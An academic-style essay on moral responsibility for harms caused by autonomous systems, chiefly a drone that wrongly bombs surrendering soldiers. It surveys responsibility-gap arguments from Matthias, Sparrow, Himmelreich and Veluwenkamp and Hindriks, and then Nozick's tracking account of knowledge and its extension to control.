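# Control and responsibility for what systems designed by others do

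## Who answers for a system that someone else designed

Moral responsibility is a relation between a person and something they did or brought about. When people are responsible for something, others may properly ask them for reasons, and may sometimes praise or blame them. Most accounts tie responsibility to control, so people answer for what was up to them. This is easy to apply when someone acts directly, but harder when they start a system that others designed and that then selects its own actions without human approval. Much of the philosophical work on this problem concerns autonomous weapons, though driverless vehicles and software agents raise it too.

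*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) describes a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. The drone comes upon a column of enemy soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender, wrongly identifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them. No human approved the strike. If the drone had been remotely controlled, a person whom some armed forces call the Joint Terminal Attack Controller would have approved it, and that person would probably be responsible. The autonomous drone "decides" to bomb only in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop at a traffic light.

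Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, earlier described a similar bombing in which the weapon has full information that the soldiers are surrendering but bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Himmelreich calls this an error of intent and the misidentification an error of belief, and argues that the difference does not affect the commander's control, since the commander risks either error by sending the drone out.

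### Designer, deployer and operator

Such a system has a designer, a deployer and an operator. The designer builds it and so determines how it distinguishes legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. The deployer, here the commander, puts it to use. The operator runs or supervises it while it works. One person can hold several roles, and many people can share the same role. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) lists data scientists, programmers, safety engineers, managers, manufacturers and certification bodies among those who may have had a part in what an AI system does. Having so many contributors makes it hard to trace a result fairly to any one of them, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

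In the drone case, nobody is operating the drone when it strikes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats the missing operator as the main difference from older machines, for which people usually hold the operator responsible. An AI agent may even keep working after its owner has died. But responsibility can be assigned unfairly even when a system has an operator. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but still think the result was unfair given the well-documented engineering failures behind the crash. With software agents, there are more parties who might be responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of such agents, leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation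 that deployed the agent.

The commander decided that the drone would fly, where it would patrol and what its instruction was. Whether it would attack, whom and when depended on the drone and on what it encountered. The designers did not decide these things either. Porter and colleagues explain that engineers often leave systems that use machine learning under-specified, which means that the system can reach a goal without explicit instructions for doing so. Nobody had written down beforehand what the drone should do about this column of soldiers.

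### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as each necessary, and together sufficient, for moral responsibility. Ordinary excuses deny one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who takes someone else's lunch at a cafeteria. Blaming him seems wrong if a bully forced him to do it, because he had no choice, or if he reasonably mistook the lunch for his own, because he did not know it was someone else's.

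The traditional account of control requires that the person could have done otherwise. The commander easily meets this requirement for the order, since nobody in the story forces the commander to give it. It is much less clear whether the commander meets it for the bombing of these soldiers. The commander could have prevented the bombing by keeping the drone at home, but had no way to single out this attack and allow or forbid it.

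Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be to blame, it seems that he must have been aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might come of it and, on some views, that he had an alternative. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, though most philosophers would not accept it if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he had ignored a warning sign.

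Philosophers disagree about how specific John's foresight must be. Some require him to have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others think it enough that he believed someone might get hurt. This matters a great deal for the commander, who could hardly have foreseen that the drone would misread this column on this day, but could easily have foreseen that it might at some point attack people it should not. Himmelreich thinks general foresight is enough. He argues that no soldier or machine is perfect at telling targets apart, that armed forces test new weapons and inform commanders of the failure rates, and that the standard of care plausibly rises with the stakes. The argument is persuasive, but it would not convince someone who holds the stricter view of foresight, and Himmelreich does not present it as conclusive.

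### Looking back, looking forward, and blame

The word "responsible" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. Sometimes it means only that someone caused something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* points out that a person who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has caused the explosion but may not be morally responsible for it. "Responsible" can also mean having a duty, as when a commander is responsible for managing the risks of a mission before anything has gone wrong. Such duties can be unreasonable. Porter and colleagues give the example of expecting a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously.

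The dispute over the drone concerns responsibility for something that has already happened. This is connected to forward-looking responsibility, because a bad result is often someone's fault because they breached a duty.

Looking back does not always mean blaming, however. Himmelreich illustrates this with a mountain rescue. An injured climber will die without help, and everyone involved knows the rescue is dangerous. The rescue commander orders the rangers to try, but the climber and one of the rangers die. It is fair to ask the commander why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps to expect an apology to those the decision harmed. Being answerable means being open to such demands. Blame requires something more, such as negligence or recklessness in the commander's decision, and the example includes nothing of that kind.

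The distinction makes it easier to see how the drone's commander could be responsible, but it also weakens that claim. Sparrow understands moral responsibility as being a fitting target of praise or blame, and consequently of reward or punishment. He also thinks that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. An answerable commander could partly meet that demand, but this would probably not be enough for Sparrow, since he is asking whom one could justly try for a war crime. Some philosophers treat answerability as a separate kind of responsibility, while Himmelreich calls it one aspect of responsibility and takes no side on whether there are several kinds.

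### What would have happened

A natural way to judge whether someone controlled an event is to ask what would have happened if they had acted differently. The answer is a counterfactual conditional, such as "If John had not pressed the button, Mary would not have fallen."

The wording matters, as a well-known pair of sentences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is hard to deny, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is a much bolder claim, because it needs something like a second assassin in reserve. Only the second kind of sentence is a counterfactual. The name is slightly misleading, because the "if" part can be true. One can ask what would happen if the commander gave the order even though the commander did give it.

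Only one course of events ever takes place, so what happened cannot by itself show whether such a sentence is true. Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* summarises the standard view, on which "If p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true if q holds in all the situations where p holds that most closely resemble the actual one. For the treadmill, the closest situation has the same room, the same wiring and Mary in the same spot, but John's hand is in his pocket. The belt stays still and Mary stays on her feet, so the sentence about John is true. A fault in the wiring could have started the belt at that very moment, but that situation departs further from what happened, so it does not make the sentence false.

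How close two situations are depends on how much weight each respect of similarity gets, and philosophers disagree about the weights. This disagreement matters for control. Suppose the drone finds the column only because the sky is clear. If cloudy days count as similar situations, the bombing would not always have followed the order, though perhaps it would have if the weather must stay the same. Himmelreich defines control in terms of "all relevantly similar situations" but sets aside the question of which situations those are.

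### Particular and general outcomes

The answer also depends on how one describes what happened. Suppose a shopper orders a brown loaf from a supermarket, lets the staff choose which one, and receives a seeded loaf. Without the order, no loaf would have come. If the shelf had been stocked slightly differently, a brown loaf would still have come, though quite possibly another one. The order made the difference to the general outcome, that some brown loaf arrived, which could have come about in several ways, but it left open the particular outcome, that this seeded loaf arrived.

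Himmelreich separates two outcomes of the commander's order in much the same way. The first is the particular outcome that the drone bombs these targets, and the second is that it bombs some targets or none. Himmelreich calls the second a probabilistic outcome, which is one kind of general outcome. It covers every way the mission might go, including a patrol on which no bomb falls. The possible situations in which the particular outcome occurs are therefore a subset of those in which the general one occurs.

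Himmelreich includes the deployment in the outcome he describes, in which the drone is out on its mission and bombs some targets or none. Without the deployment, "some targets or none" sounds bound to be true whatever anyone does. If the commander had given no order, there would have been no mission and no such outcome.

The comparison with bread fails in one important respect. The shopper can be content with any of the loaves, but for the commander, one outcome may be a lawful attack and another the killing of people who have surrendered. Someone who says that the commander controlled only the general outcome therefore leaves out what made the bombing wrong, and needs to explain how responsibility for the general outcome can still be serious.

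### The machine as a minimal agent

Few authors in this debate think the drone itself should answer for the bombing, but most do not regard it as a mere tool either. Himmelreich calls it a merely minimal agent, meaning that it can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does. Animals are also minimal agents and, on some views, so are organised groups.

Whether a machine can be an agent at all is controversial. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes an intentional agent as an entity that acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The paper draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to answer the objection that a machine's beliefs are only a convenient fiction. It argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps even indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is at least good evidence that the system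 is an agent. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects this for large language models, arguing that neither mapping inputs to probable outputs nor drawing randomly from those outputs amounts to a choice. If the same were true of the drone, it would be more like long-range artillery, and Sparrow accepts that the officer who decided to fire remains responsible when a shell lands off target.

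There is more agreement that the machine cannot be morally responsible, although the reasons differ. Some authors cite its lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of its own. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system is not responsible because it cannot choose to act otherwise. An old objection to this kind of argument is that if determinism is true, people may be unable to do otherwise either, yet many philosophers still hold them responsible. Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would be empty unless it could suffer in a way that people took seriously. He accepts that a machine that could suffer like that would be a full moral person, but doubts that there will ever be one.

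Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make and carry out a wide range of decisions but do not grasp the full moral weight of what they do, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible as one would an adult. He places autonomous weapons in a similarly uneasy position, as more than tools but less than full moral agents. Because such a system makes choices it cannot answer for, some authors have concluded that there may be a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one is.

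Yet a person sent the drone out and could have kept it on the ground. If a person controls whether a system acts, but not what it does each time, what is that person responsible for?

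## The argument that no one is responsible

One possible answer is that the person is responsible for starting the system, but no one is responsible for some of what it then does. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Sparrow made a similar argument three years later and concluded that it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

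### Machines that learn

Matthias begins with how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer explains, often in a manual, what the machine will do, and a buyer who uses it as described takes over control of it and is responsible for the results. The same division applies to a candle, though nobody needs a manual for one. A person who burns the house down with it is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since the user had no reason to expect that.

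Matthias accepts that no one is responsible for some accidents. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. Nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society bears the cost.

Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was, and uses this record to avoid bad ground later. If it falls into a hole, the technician can point out that no command from Earth sent it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves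 its battery and then runs into a child.

These cases differ from the sandstorm because the errors come with the design. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to try things that may not work, so its maker cannot remove the errors without removing the learning. The maker may still know how often the errors happen. Matthias considers an example in which 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but says that such a figure is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. He seems to dismiss the figure too quickly, because a manufacturer who knows the error rate has decided to sell the lift anyway, and we can ask whether that decision was reasonable. Matthias comes close to granting this when he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, though he treats it as a separate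 point.

### Ruling out the candidates

Sparrow considers who could justly stand trial for bombing the surrendering soldiers. The designers could, if they had been negligent. But they may have told the armed forces that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case those who deploy it accept that risk. Sparrow clears the designers mainly because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

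The commander is harder to clear of responsibility, because Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, since the commander's orders then influence what it does without determining it. Sparrow argues that unpredictability alone does not explain the difference, because sending a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than dropping a bomb from a great height, yet the child could still do something else. He admits that the meaning of this "could" remains somewhat mysterious, which is a serious weakness, because his case for clearing the commander depends on it.

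Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible because nobody could meaningfully punish it. Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to give this up as combat gets faster and enemies learn to disrupt communications. Human approval may also not be enough, since a pilot who fires at an aircraft because a computer has marked it as hostile is relying on the computer's decision.

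Applied to the drone, the argument has these steps:

1. Someone ought to be responsible for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers.
2. A person is responsible for an event only if that person had control over it.
3. The designers had no control over the bombing, or not enough.
4. The commander had no control over the bombing, or not enough.
5. The drone is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible.
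6. There are no other candidates.
7. So no one is responsible for the bombing, although someone ought to be.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are about control. Premise 5 is Sparrow's, since Matthias discusses only the people involved. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them like vermin. He therefore concludes from the gap in responsibility that the weapons should be banned. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

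Himmelreich disputes premise 4 because he thinks the commander controlled a more general outcome and that this is enough. Premise 6 also looks doubtful, because manufacturers and regulators help decide which machines are used and where.

### What counts as a gap

Himmelreich noticed that the literature had no precise definition of a responsibility gap and proposed one with three conditions: a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

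Himmelreich includes the first condition to exclude floods and landslides, which also kill people without anyone being responsible. It still covers animals, and he admits that this makes the definition look too broad. Control matters to the second condition, because premises 2 to 4 are supposed to explain why no person is responsible. The third condition is meant to explain why something seems to be missing. Whether the drone meets it depends on the details. If the drone made a mistake that a careful soldier could also have made, the soldier might have had an excuse, so there would be no gap.

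The survey *Responsibility Gaps* contains a looser definition, on which there is a gap when the leading theories of responsibility allow less responsibility than robust intuitions suggest someone should bear. On this view there can be a gap even when someone is partly responsible. For example, a court might find that the commander sent the drone out a little hastily, but that much responsibility could still seem far too little for the deaths of a whole column of soldiers.

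### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four problems and argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of them.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | An avoidable crash of an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
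| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to each other | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis reached with the help of AI |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's system for its decisions |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | Managers who look only at the technical benefits of a product |

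Some of the causes are older than AI, such as the problem of many hands in large bureaucracies and companies. Learning systems make this problem worse because they are less predictable, and the users of opaque ones also cannot explain what happened.

A theory of control bears most directly on culpability. If it showed that the commander had control, the commander could not use lack of control as an excuse, though ignorance might still be one. It would also show that lack of control had never created a gap in this case. The theory could help somewhat with moral accountability too, because others could properly ask a commander who controlled the mission why it was worth the risk. It would not make the drone's workings easier to explain.

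The other two gaps need different remedies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors in some US states who were unable or unwilling to explain failures in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. A definition of control would not get these contractors to disclose anything. Active responsibility can fail among soldiers who know the law well but have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think meaningful human control can help with all four gaps, but they use the term for a way of designing systems and institutions, which is much more than an account of when someone is in control.

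### The reply that there are no gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of such a gap is incoherent, setting out premise by premise an argument they had earlier given more informally. They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human is open to blame for it.

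They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. They conclude that if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, so the two parts of the definition cannot both be true.

The argument depends heavily on that definition. None of Himmelreich's three conditions involves fitting blame, and all three could be true together. The principle that reasons require possibility is also open to doubt, since a person who has lost all their money still seems to have a reason to repay a friend. So the argument refutes at most one version of the idea.

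Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think people believe in gaps because they move too quickly from a bad result to the conclusion that someone deserves blame. Agents deserve no blame if they have a justification or an excuse, or if they are exempt. Someone who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because their mother needs urgent care has a justification. A sober, careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes has an excuse. Young children are exempt because they cannot yet respond to moral reasons well enough, and a machine that is only a minimal agent is exempt too.

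People may also overlook someone who is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but could have avoided it by not getting into the car. This is an example of tracing, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend to cases with two people. Someone who sabotages another person's car may be responsible for the accident that follows. Similarly, negligent engineers may be to blame for a self-driving car's crash even though they were not at the scene. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use this to answer the worry that people could escape blame by acting through machines. Anyone who deliberately sets up a machine to do wrong for that purpose is indirectly to blame for what it does.

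They list designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators among those who could be indirectly to blame, but surprisingly omit deployers such as the commander. They hold regulators responsible for whether and where people may use a machine, and a commander makes a similar decision about each flight. Including deployers would strengthen their reply.

Finally, they criticise comparing the machine with a human adult, as Sparrow does when he says that a person who had bombed the soldiers would face a war crimes charge, and as Himmelreich does in his definition. They argue that if the machine is a minimal agent, the right comparison is with a young child, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child does harm. But Sparrow also draws a comparison with child soldiers, and he finds child armies terrifying precisely because the children kill without being responsible. The drone is more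 like an armed child whom adults have sent to fight than a toddler who breaks a vase. This supports Sparrow's view that the situation is serious but counts against his conclusion that no one is responsible, because most people would blame the adults.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap. An agent has a control gap when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drone may never have this ability, but its makers can build it to act as if it did, for instance by holding fire when soldiers raise a white flag.

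How much control an agent should have depends on risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable for an agent of its kind. On their view, a drunk driver has a control gap that a sober driver lacks, even if both crash. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a machine would then be acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may be higher, because people may forgive human weaknesses but not similar faults in a machine.

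A control gap can exist before anyone gets hurt. A drone that cannot recognise a surrender has such a gap from its first flight, even if nobody ever tries to surrender to it. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to prevent these gaps. If they neglect that duty, they are directly to blame for the gap and indirectly for any harm that results.

There are four ways to close a control gap. Makers could turn the machine into a full moral agent, which is a remote prospect for a drone. They could also give its operators meaningful human control, so that the operators understand the machine and can intervene in time. Both would increase the control that the machine has or imitates. Safety engineering instead reduces how much control the machine needs, by adding barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage. Companies already do this with software that caps the financial risks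 their employees can take. The last option is social control, through law or self-regulation, such as a rule that drones must keep a certain distance from built-up areas.

All of this can happen before an accident, which is an advantage over arguing about blame afterwards. But deciding who is to blame still matters, and it can be difficult even when someone clearly is at fault.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, addresses this difficulty by arguing that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into two. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame. A control misalignment exists when control does not lie where it should. If someone skipped a test of the drone's software and the records have disappeared, a person is to blame for the bombing, but nobody can find out who. This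 would be an epistemic gap, and better record-keeping could have prevented it. If the test had instead shown that the drone needed supervision, but no one had the means to supervise it, the problem would be a control misalignment, even if everybody knew who had decided what.

In 2024 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set aside such difficulties in identifying who is responsible, considering them less fundamental than a true lack of responsibility. The new division treats them as a separate category, and is probably closer to what an investigator or a bereaved family would face in practice. But it does not help when everyone knows all the facts and still nobody is to blame.

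### Harms that no one could foresee

Suppose that the designers tested the drone against every known standard, regulators approved it, and the commander studied the test results before sending it out. The drone kept learning over months in service. It came to classify a raised white cloth as a weapon, which nobody could have foreseen, and then bombed the column.

Indirect blame does not cover this case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that people are blameworthy only if they knew, or should have known, that they were doing wrong or that the consequences would be unacceptable. Here nobody knew or should have known this at any stage, so they would have to say that the bombing was a blameless accident. Their position is consistent, since every harm is either someone's fault, perhaps indirectly, or no one's. But for the machines that worried Matthias most, their reply depends entirely on the claim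 that no blame is fitting.

In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) reach a different verdict on this kind of case. They suggest that engineers and users have a duty to give a learning system exemplary training data, but that if inexplicable harm still follows, a gap in accountability remains. They also explain why such harm is hard to foresee. Regulators can often approve a whole fleet of vehicles after examining one, because the thousandth should behave like the first. But systems that keep learning after they leave the factory can come to behave differently from each other, and it may be hard to tell whether an error came from the design or from what one of them learned.

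One reply is that the designers should have expected a learning machine to do something unexpected sooner or later. If one mission in 1,000 ended in a wrongful attack that nobody could have predicted in detail, there would be about five such attacks in 5,000 missions, and everyone involved would have known roughly how many to expect. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call all five blameless if that risk was morally acceptable, but if it was too high, the people who should have reduced it are to blame for all five.

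Simpson and Müller propose treating AI failures like bridge collapses. When a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is culpable. The same would hold for AI, provided that failures are as rare as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because it is still unclear whether anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as they can for bridges. They also worry that engineers would set the standard and sincerely believe they had done enough when the public disagreed. The same objections apply to the acceptable risk that defines a control gap.

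Victims must still make sense of a death or other harm for which nobody can justifiably be held responsible. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* examines how people can do this, and gives an important role to the reactive attitudes, which are responses such as resentment and gratitude. This suggests that proving nobody is to blame would not give people everything they want from an account of responsibility, though it does not show that somebody must be to blame.

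Defenders of the gap can give a better answer by returning to what Sparrow requires. He accepts that accidents sometimes happen in war for which nobody could justly be held responsible, but he objects to a weapon with which this is typically so. The example of the sober driver does not answer this objection, because on most drives the driver would be responsible for a mistake. The principle that reasons require possibility does not answer it either, because Sparrow's demand applies to people who are deciding whether to use the weapon, and they can satisfy it by not using it.

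This answer also shows why a control gap cannot simply replace a responsibility gap. A weapon that wrongly killed far fewer people than human soldiers do might have no control gap, but Sparrow would still object to it if nobody could answer for the deaths it caused. His objection is debatable, because people in a war zone might well prefer the safer weapon even if it left them with no one to blame.

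Sparrow's comparison with anti-personnel mines creates a further difficulty for him. He says mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Yet a soldier who lays a minefield beside a village seems plainly responsible when a villager steps on a mine, despite having no control over which villager it would be or when. If so, people can be responsible for a death without having chosen the victim, and the commander's lack of control over which target the drone selects is not enough to clear the commander.

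## Nozick's tracking conditions for knowledge and action

Whether a villager steps on a mine depends on the soldier's decision to lay the minefield. To define this dependence precisely, several philosophers have borrowed from the account of knowledge in Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Nozick wanted to explain how knowing something differs from merely being right about it.

### Four conditions for knowledge

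Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged version of the account, holds that a person S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. S would not hold this belief if p were false.
4. S would hold it if p were true.

Conditions 3 and 4 are counterfactual conditionals, so they concern only situations close to the actual one. Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when both conditions hold for it.

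*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) illustrates the conditions with a tennis match. Rain stops the Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal, and the BBC shows last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. A man who thinks he is watching this year's final sees Federer serve for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is the new champion. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Conditions 1 and 2 hold, because Federer is the champion and the man believes it. He also has good grounds for his belief. But condition 3 fails, because if Federer had lost, the man would have seen the same old match and would still believe that Federer had won. So he does not know who the champion is.

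Nozick reads condition 4 as covering other close situations in which p is true, so it adds to conditions 1 and 2, which require only that p is true and that S believes it. He takes an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, in which someone kills a country's dictator. The newspapers report the death in their first edition, but later all the media falsely deny it, and everyone who hears the denials believes them. One person happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the original report. Condition 3 holds, because this person would not believe that the dictator was dead if he were alive. But condition 4 fails, because the person could easily have heard a denial and stopped believing the report.

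Nozick also considered a simpler requirement, that the fact cause the belief. In one of his objections, a person floats in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain. If they make him believe that he is in a tank, his being there is part of the cause of his belief. He still does not know that he is in a tank, because they could just as easily have made him believe that he was not.

### The grandmother and her method

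As they stand, the conditions give the wrong result in another of Nozick's cases. A grandmother sees her grandson running around outside and believes that he is well. If he were ill, he would have stayed at home, and the family would have told her that he was well to spare her feelings. She would still believe it, so condition 3 fails. But she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him.

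Nozick's solution, as Barrington explains in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, is to keep the method of forming the belief the same:

- Condition 3 becomes: if p were not true and S used method M to find out whether p, S would not believe, by that method, that p.
- Condition 4 becomes: if p were true and S used method M to find out whether p, S would believe, by that method, that p.

The grandmother's method is looking at the boy. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would notice. It no longer matters what she would have believed on the family's word, because relying on their word would be a different method.

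This works only if we can say what counts as the same method, and Barrington argues that Nozick has no principled way to do so. Suppose the grandmother's method is looking at her grandson, and that if he were ill he would be sitting with a book. She would think he was well and interested in the book, so condition 3 would fail again. If the method is watching him run around, suppose he would still run when ill, but sluggishly, and she would think he was getting fat. We could narrow the method further to include his running at full speed, but then he would be running at full speed even when ill, and she couldn't tell the difference. Nozick's verdict can therefore depend on how we describe the method, though methods may still be relevant to knowledge.

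### Tracking a fact but not what follows from it

Nozick rejects a plausible principle that philosophers call closure. Under this principle, someone who knows that p, and knows that p entails q, must also know that q, at least after drawing the inference.

Nozick compares his belief that he is awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem with his belief that he is not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulates his brain to make him believe he is sitting in Jerusalem. The first belief entails the second. If the first were false, he would probably be standing up, lying down or in a neighbouring town, and would not believe it. If the second were false, he would be in the tank and would still believe that he was not. So he knows that he is sitting in Jerusalem but does not know that he is not in the tank.

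Closure fails because the two beliefs must be checked against different situations. The closest situation in which he is not sitting in Jerusalem is ordinary, but the closest one in which he is in the tank is extremely remote, and he would not believe the same things in both. Nozick uses this to answer sceptics, who argue that people know almost nothing because they cannot know that they are not in such a tank. He agrees that people cannot know this, but denies that it stops them from knowing where they are sitting.

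Many critics find the failure of closure unacceptable. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) notes that on this account someone can know "p and q" without knowing q. For example, Nozick could know that he is sitting in Jerusalem and is not in a tank, because if that were false he would be standing up. Yet he would not know that he is not in a tank. Nozick accepted this consequence and thought that closure would fail on any account that makes knowledge depend on a belief's varying with the fact. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* disputes this and defends a tracking account that preserves closure by requiring that the person's reasons would not exist if the belief were false.

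### Action that tracks rightness

Nozick used tracking again in his chapter on free will. According to *Metaphysics III* (2001), he treated free will less as a prerequisite for responsibility than as something valuable in itself. The lecture handout *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019) explains his worry that if earlier causes determine our actions, or if we act at random, we are only places where things happen. He first tried the idea that people act freely when they decide how much weight their reasons have, but gave it up because he was not satisfied that such decisions would avoid being arbitrary or random. He then asked what could still be valuable about our actions if determinism were true, and answered that an action can track rightness much as a belief can track the truth.

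The simplest version of this idea has the same form as the account of knowledge. An action A tracks rightness if A is right, S does A, S would not do A if it were not right, and S would do A if it were right. But "right" can mean either permitted or mandatory, and neither meaning works in all four conditions.

Suppose first that it means permitted. Ana may give to either of two charities, and she gives to the first. She could easily have given to the second instead, when giving to the first would still have been permitted. So it is not true that she would give to the first whenever doing so was permitted, but that is no fault in her.

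Now suppose that "right" means mandatory, and that Ana must give to the first charity because she promised to. Without the promise, giving to it would have been optional, and she might well have given anyway. So it is not true that she would refrain if giving were not mandatory, but again she has done nothing wrong.

Nozick therefore uses a different sense in each condition:

- If A were not permitted, S would not do A.
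- If A were mandatory, S would do A.

A person who satisfies both would avoid what is forbidden and do what is required, but could do as they liked otherwise. *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* notes that it remains unclear which sense applies in the first condition, that A is right. When we apply these tests, we imagine different facts but the same morality. We might ask what Ana would do if the charity were a fraud, but not what she would do if fraud were acceptable.

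Motive plays the same role in Nozick's conditions for action as method does in his conditions for knowledge. Nozick imagines someone who performs a mandatory action after carefully considering whether it is right. If it had not been right, the question of its morality would never have occurred to him, and he would have done it anyway. The condition that he would not do it if it were not permitted could then fail, even though he acted on careful moral thought. The remedy is to consider only situations in which he decides from the same motive. Nozick never stated the revised conditions, so the handout reconstructs them. There must be a motive M from which S does A. If A were not permitted and S considered on the basis of M whether to do it, S would not do it. If A were mandatory and S considered on the basis of M whether to do it, S would do it.

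Nozick thought it plausible that an action can track rightness only through the person's knowledge that it is right and desire to do what is right. According to the handout, however, that desire is only one of the motives that could make an action track rightness. This seems correct, since someone who cares about other people might reliably do what is required and avoid what is forbidden without ever thinking about rightness.

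Closure fails for actions too. My going to the library may track rightness, and it entails that I go outside at some point this decade. But I would go outside this decade even if doing so were not permitted, so my going outside this decade does not track rightness.

Nozick concluded that tracking value is something we might be happy to have, but that it is not free will. The handout agrees, because it would be strange if only right actions were free. It suggests that he had instead found an account of moral worth, which an action has when it is no accident that the person did the right thing.

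Tracking rightness is not necessary for responsibility either. Fischer (2021), in *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna*, the Polish translation of an essay from 1987, gives the example of someone who steals a book from a shop knowing that it is wrong. The thief is responsible, although the action does not track rightness. Fischer adds that Nozick regarded tracking value as a moral virtue and did not claim that responsibility requires it.

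### From knowledge to control

Other authors, not Nozick himself, extended his conditions to responsibility for what systems do. Deriving an account of control from them requires reversing the direction of dependence, because in knowledge the belief varies with the fact, while in control the fact varies with the choice. A grandmother who knows that her grandson is well would believe something different if he were ill, but her believing him ill would not make him ill. Himmelreich puts the commander's order in the place of the fact and the outcome in the place of the belief, so that the outcome occurs if the commander gives the order and does not occur otherwise.

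Unlike control, action that tracks rightness requires the agent to adapt to the facts, as Ana does when her giving varies with the facts about the charity. Control reverses this relation, which also makes it morally neutral. A commander can be in control of a disaster, whereas knowledge requires a true belief and tracking rightness requires a right action.

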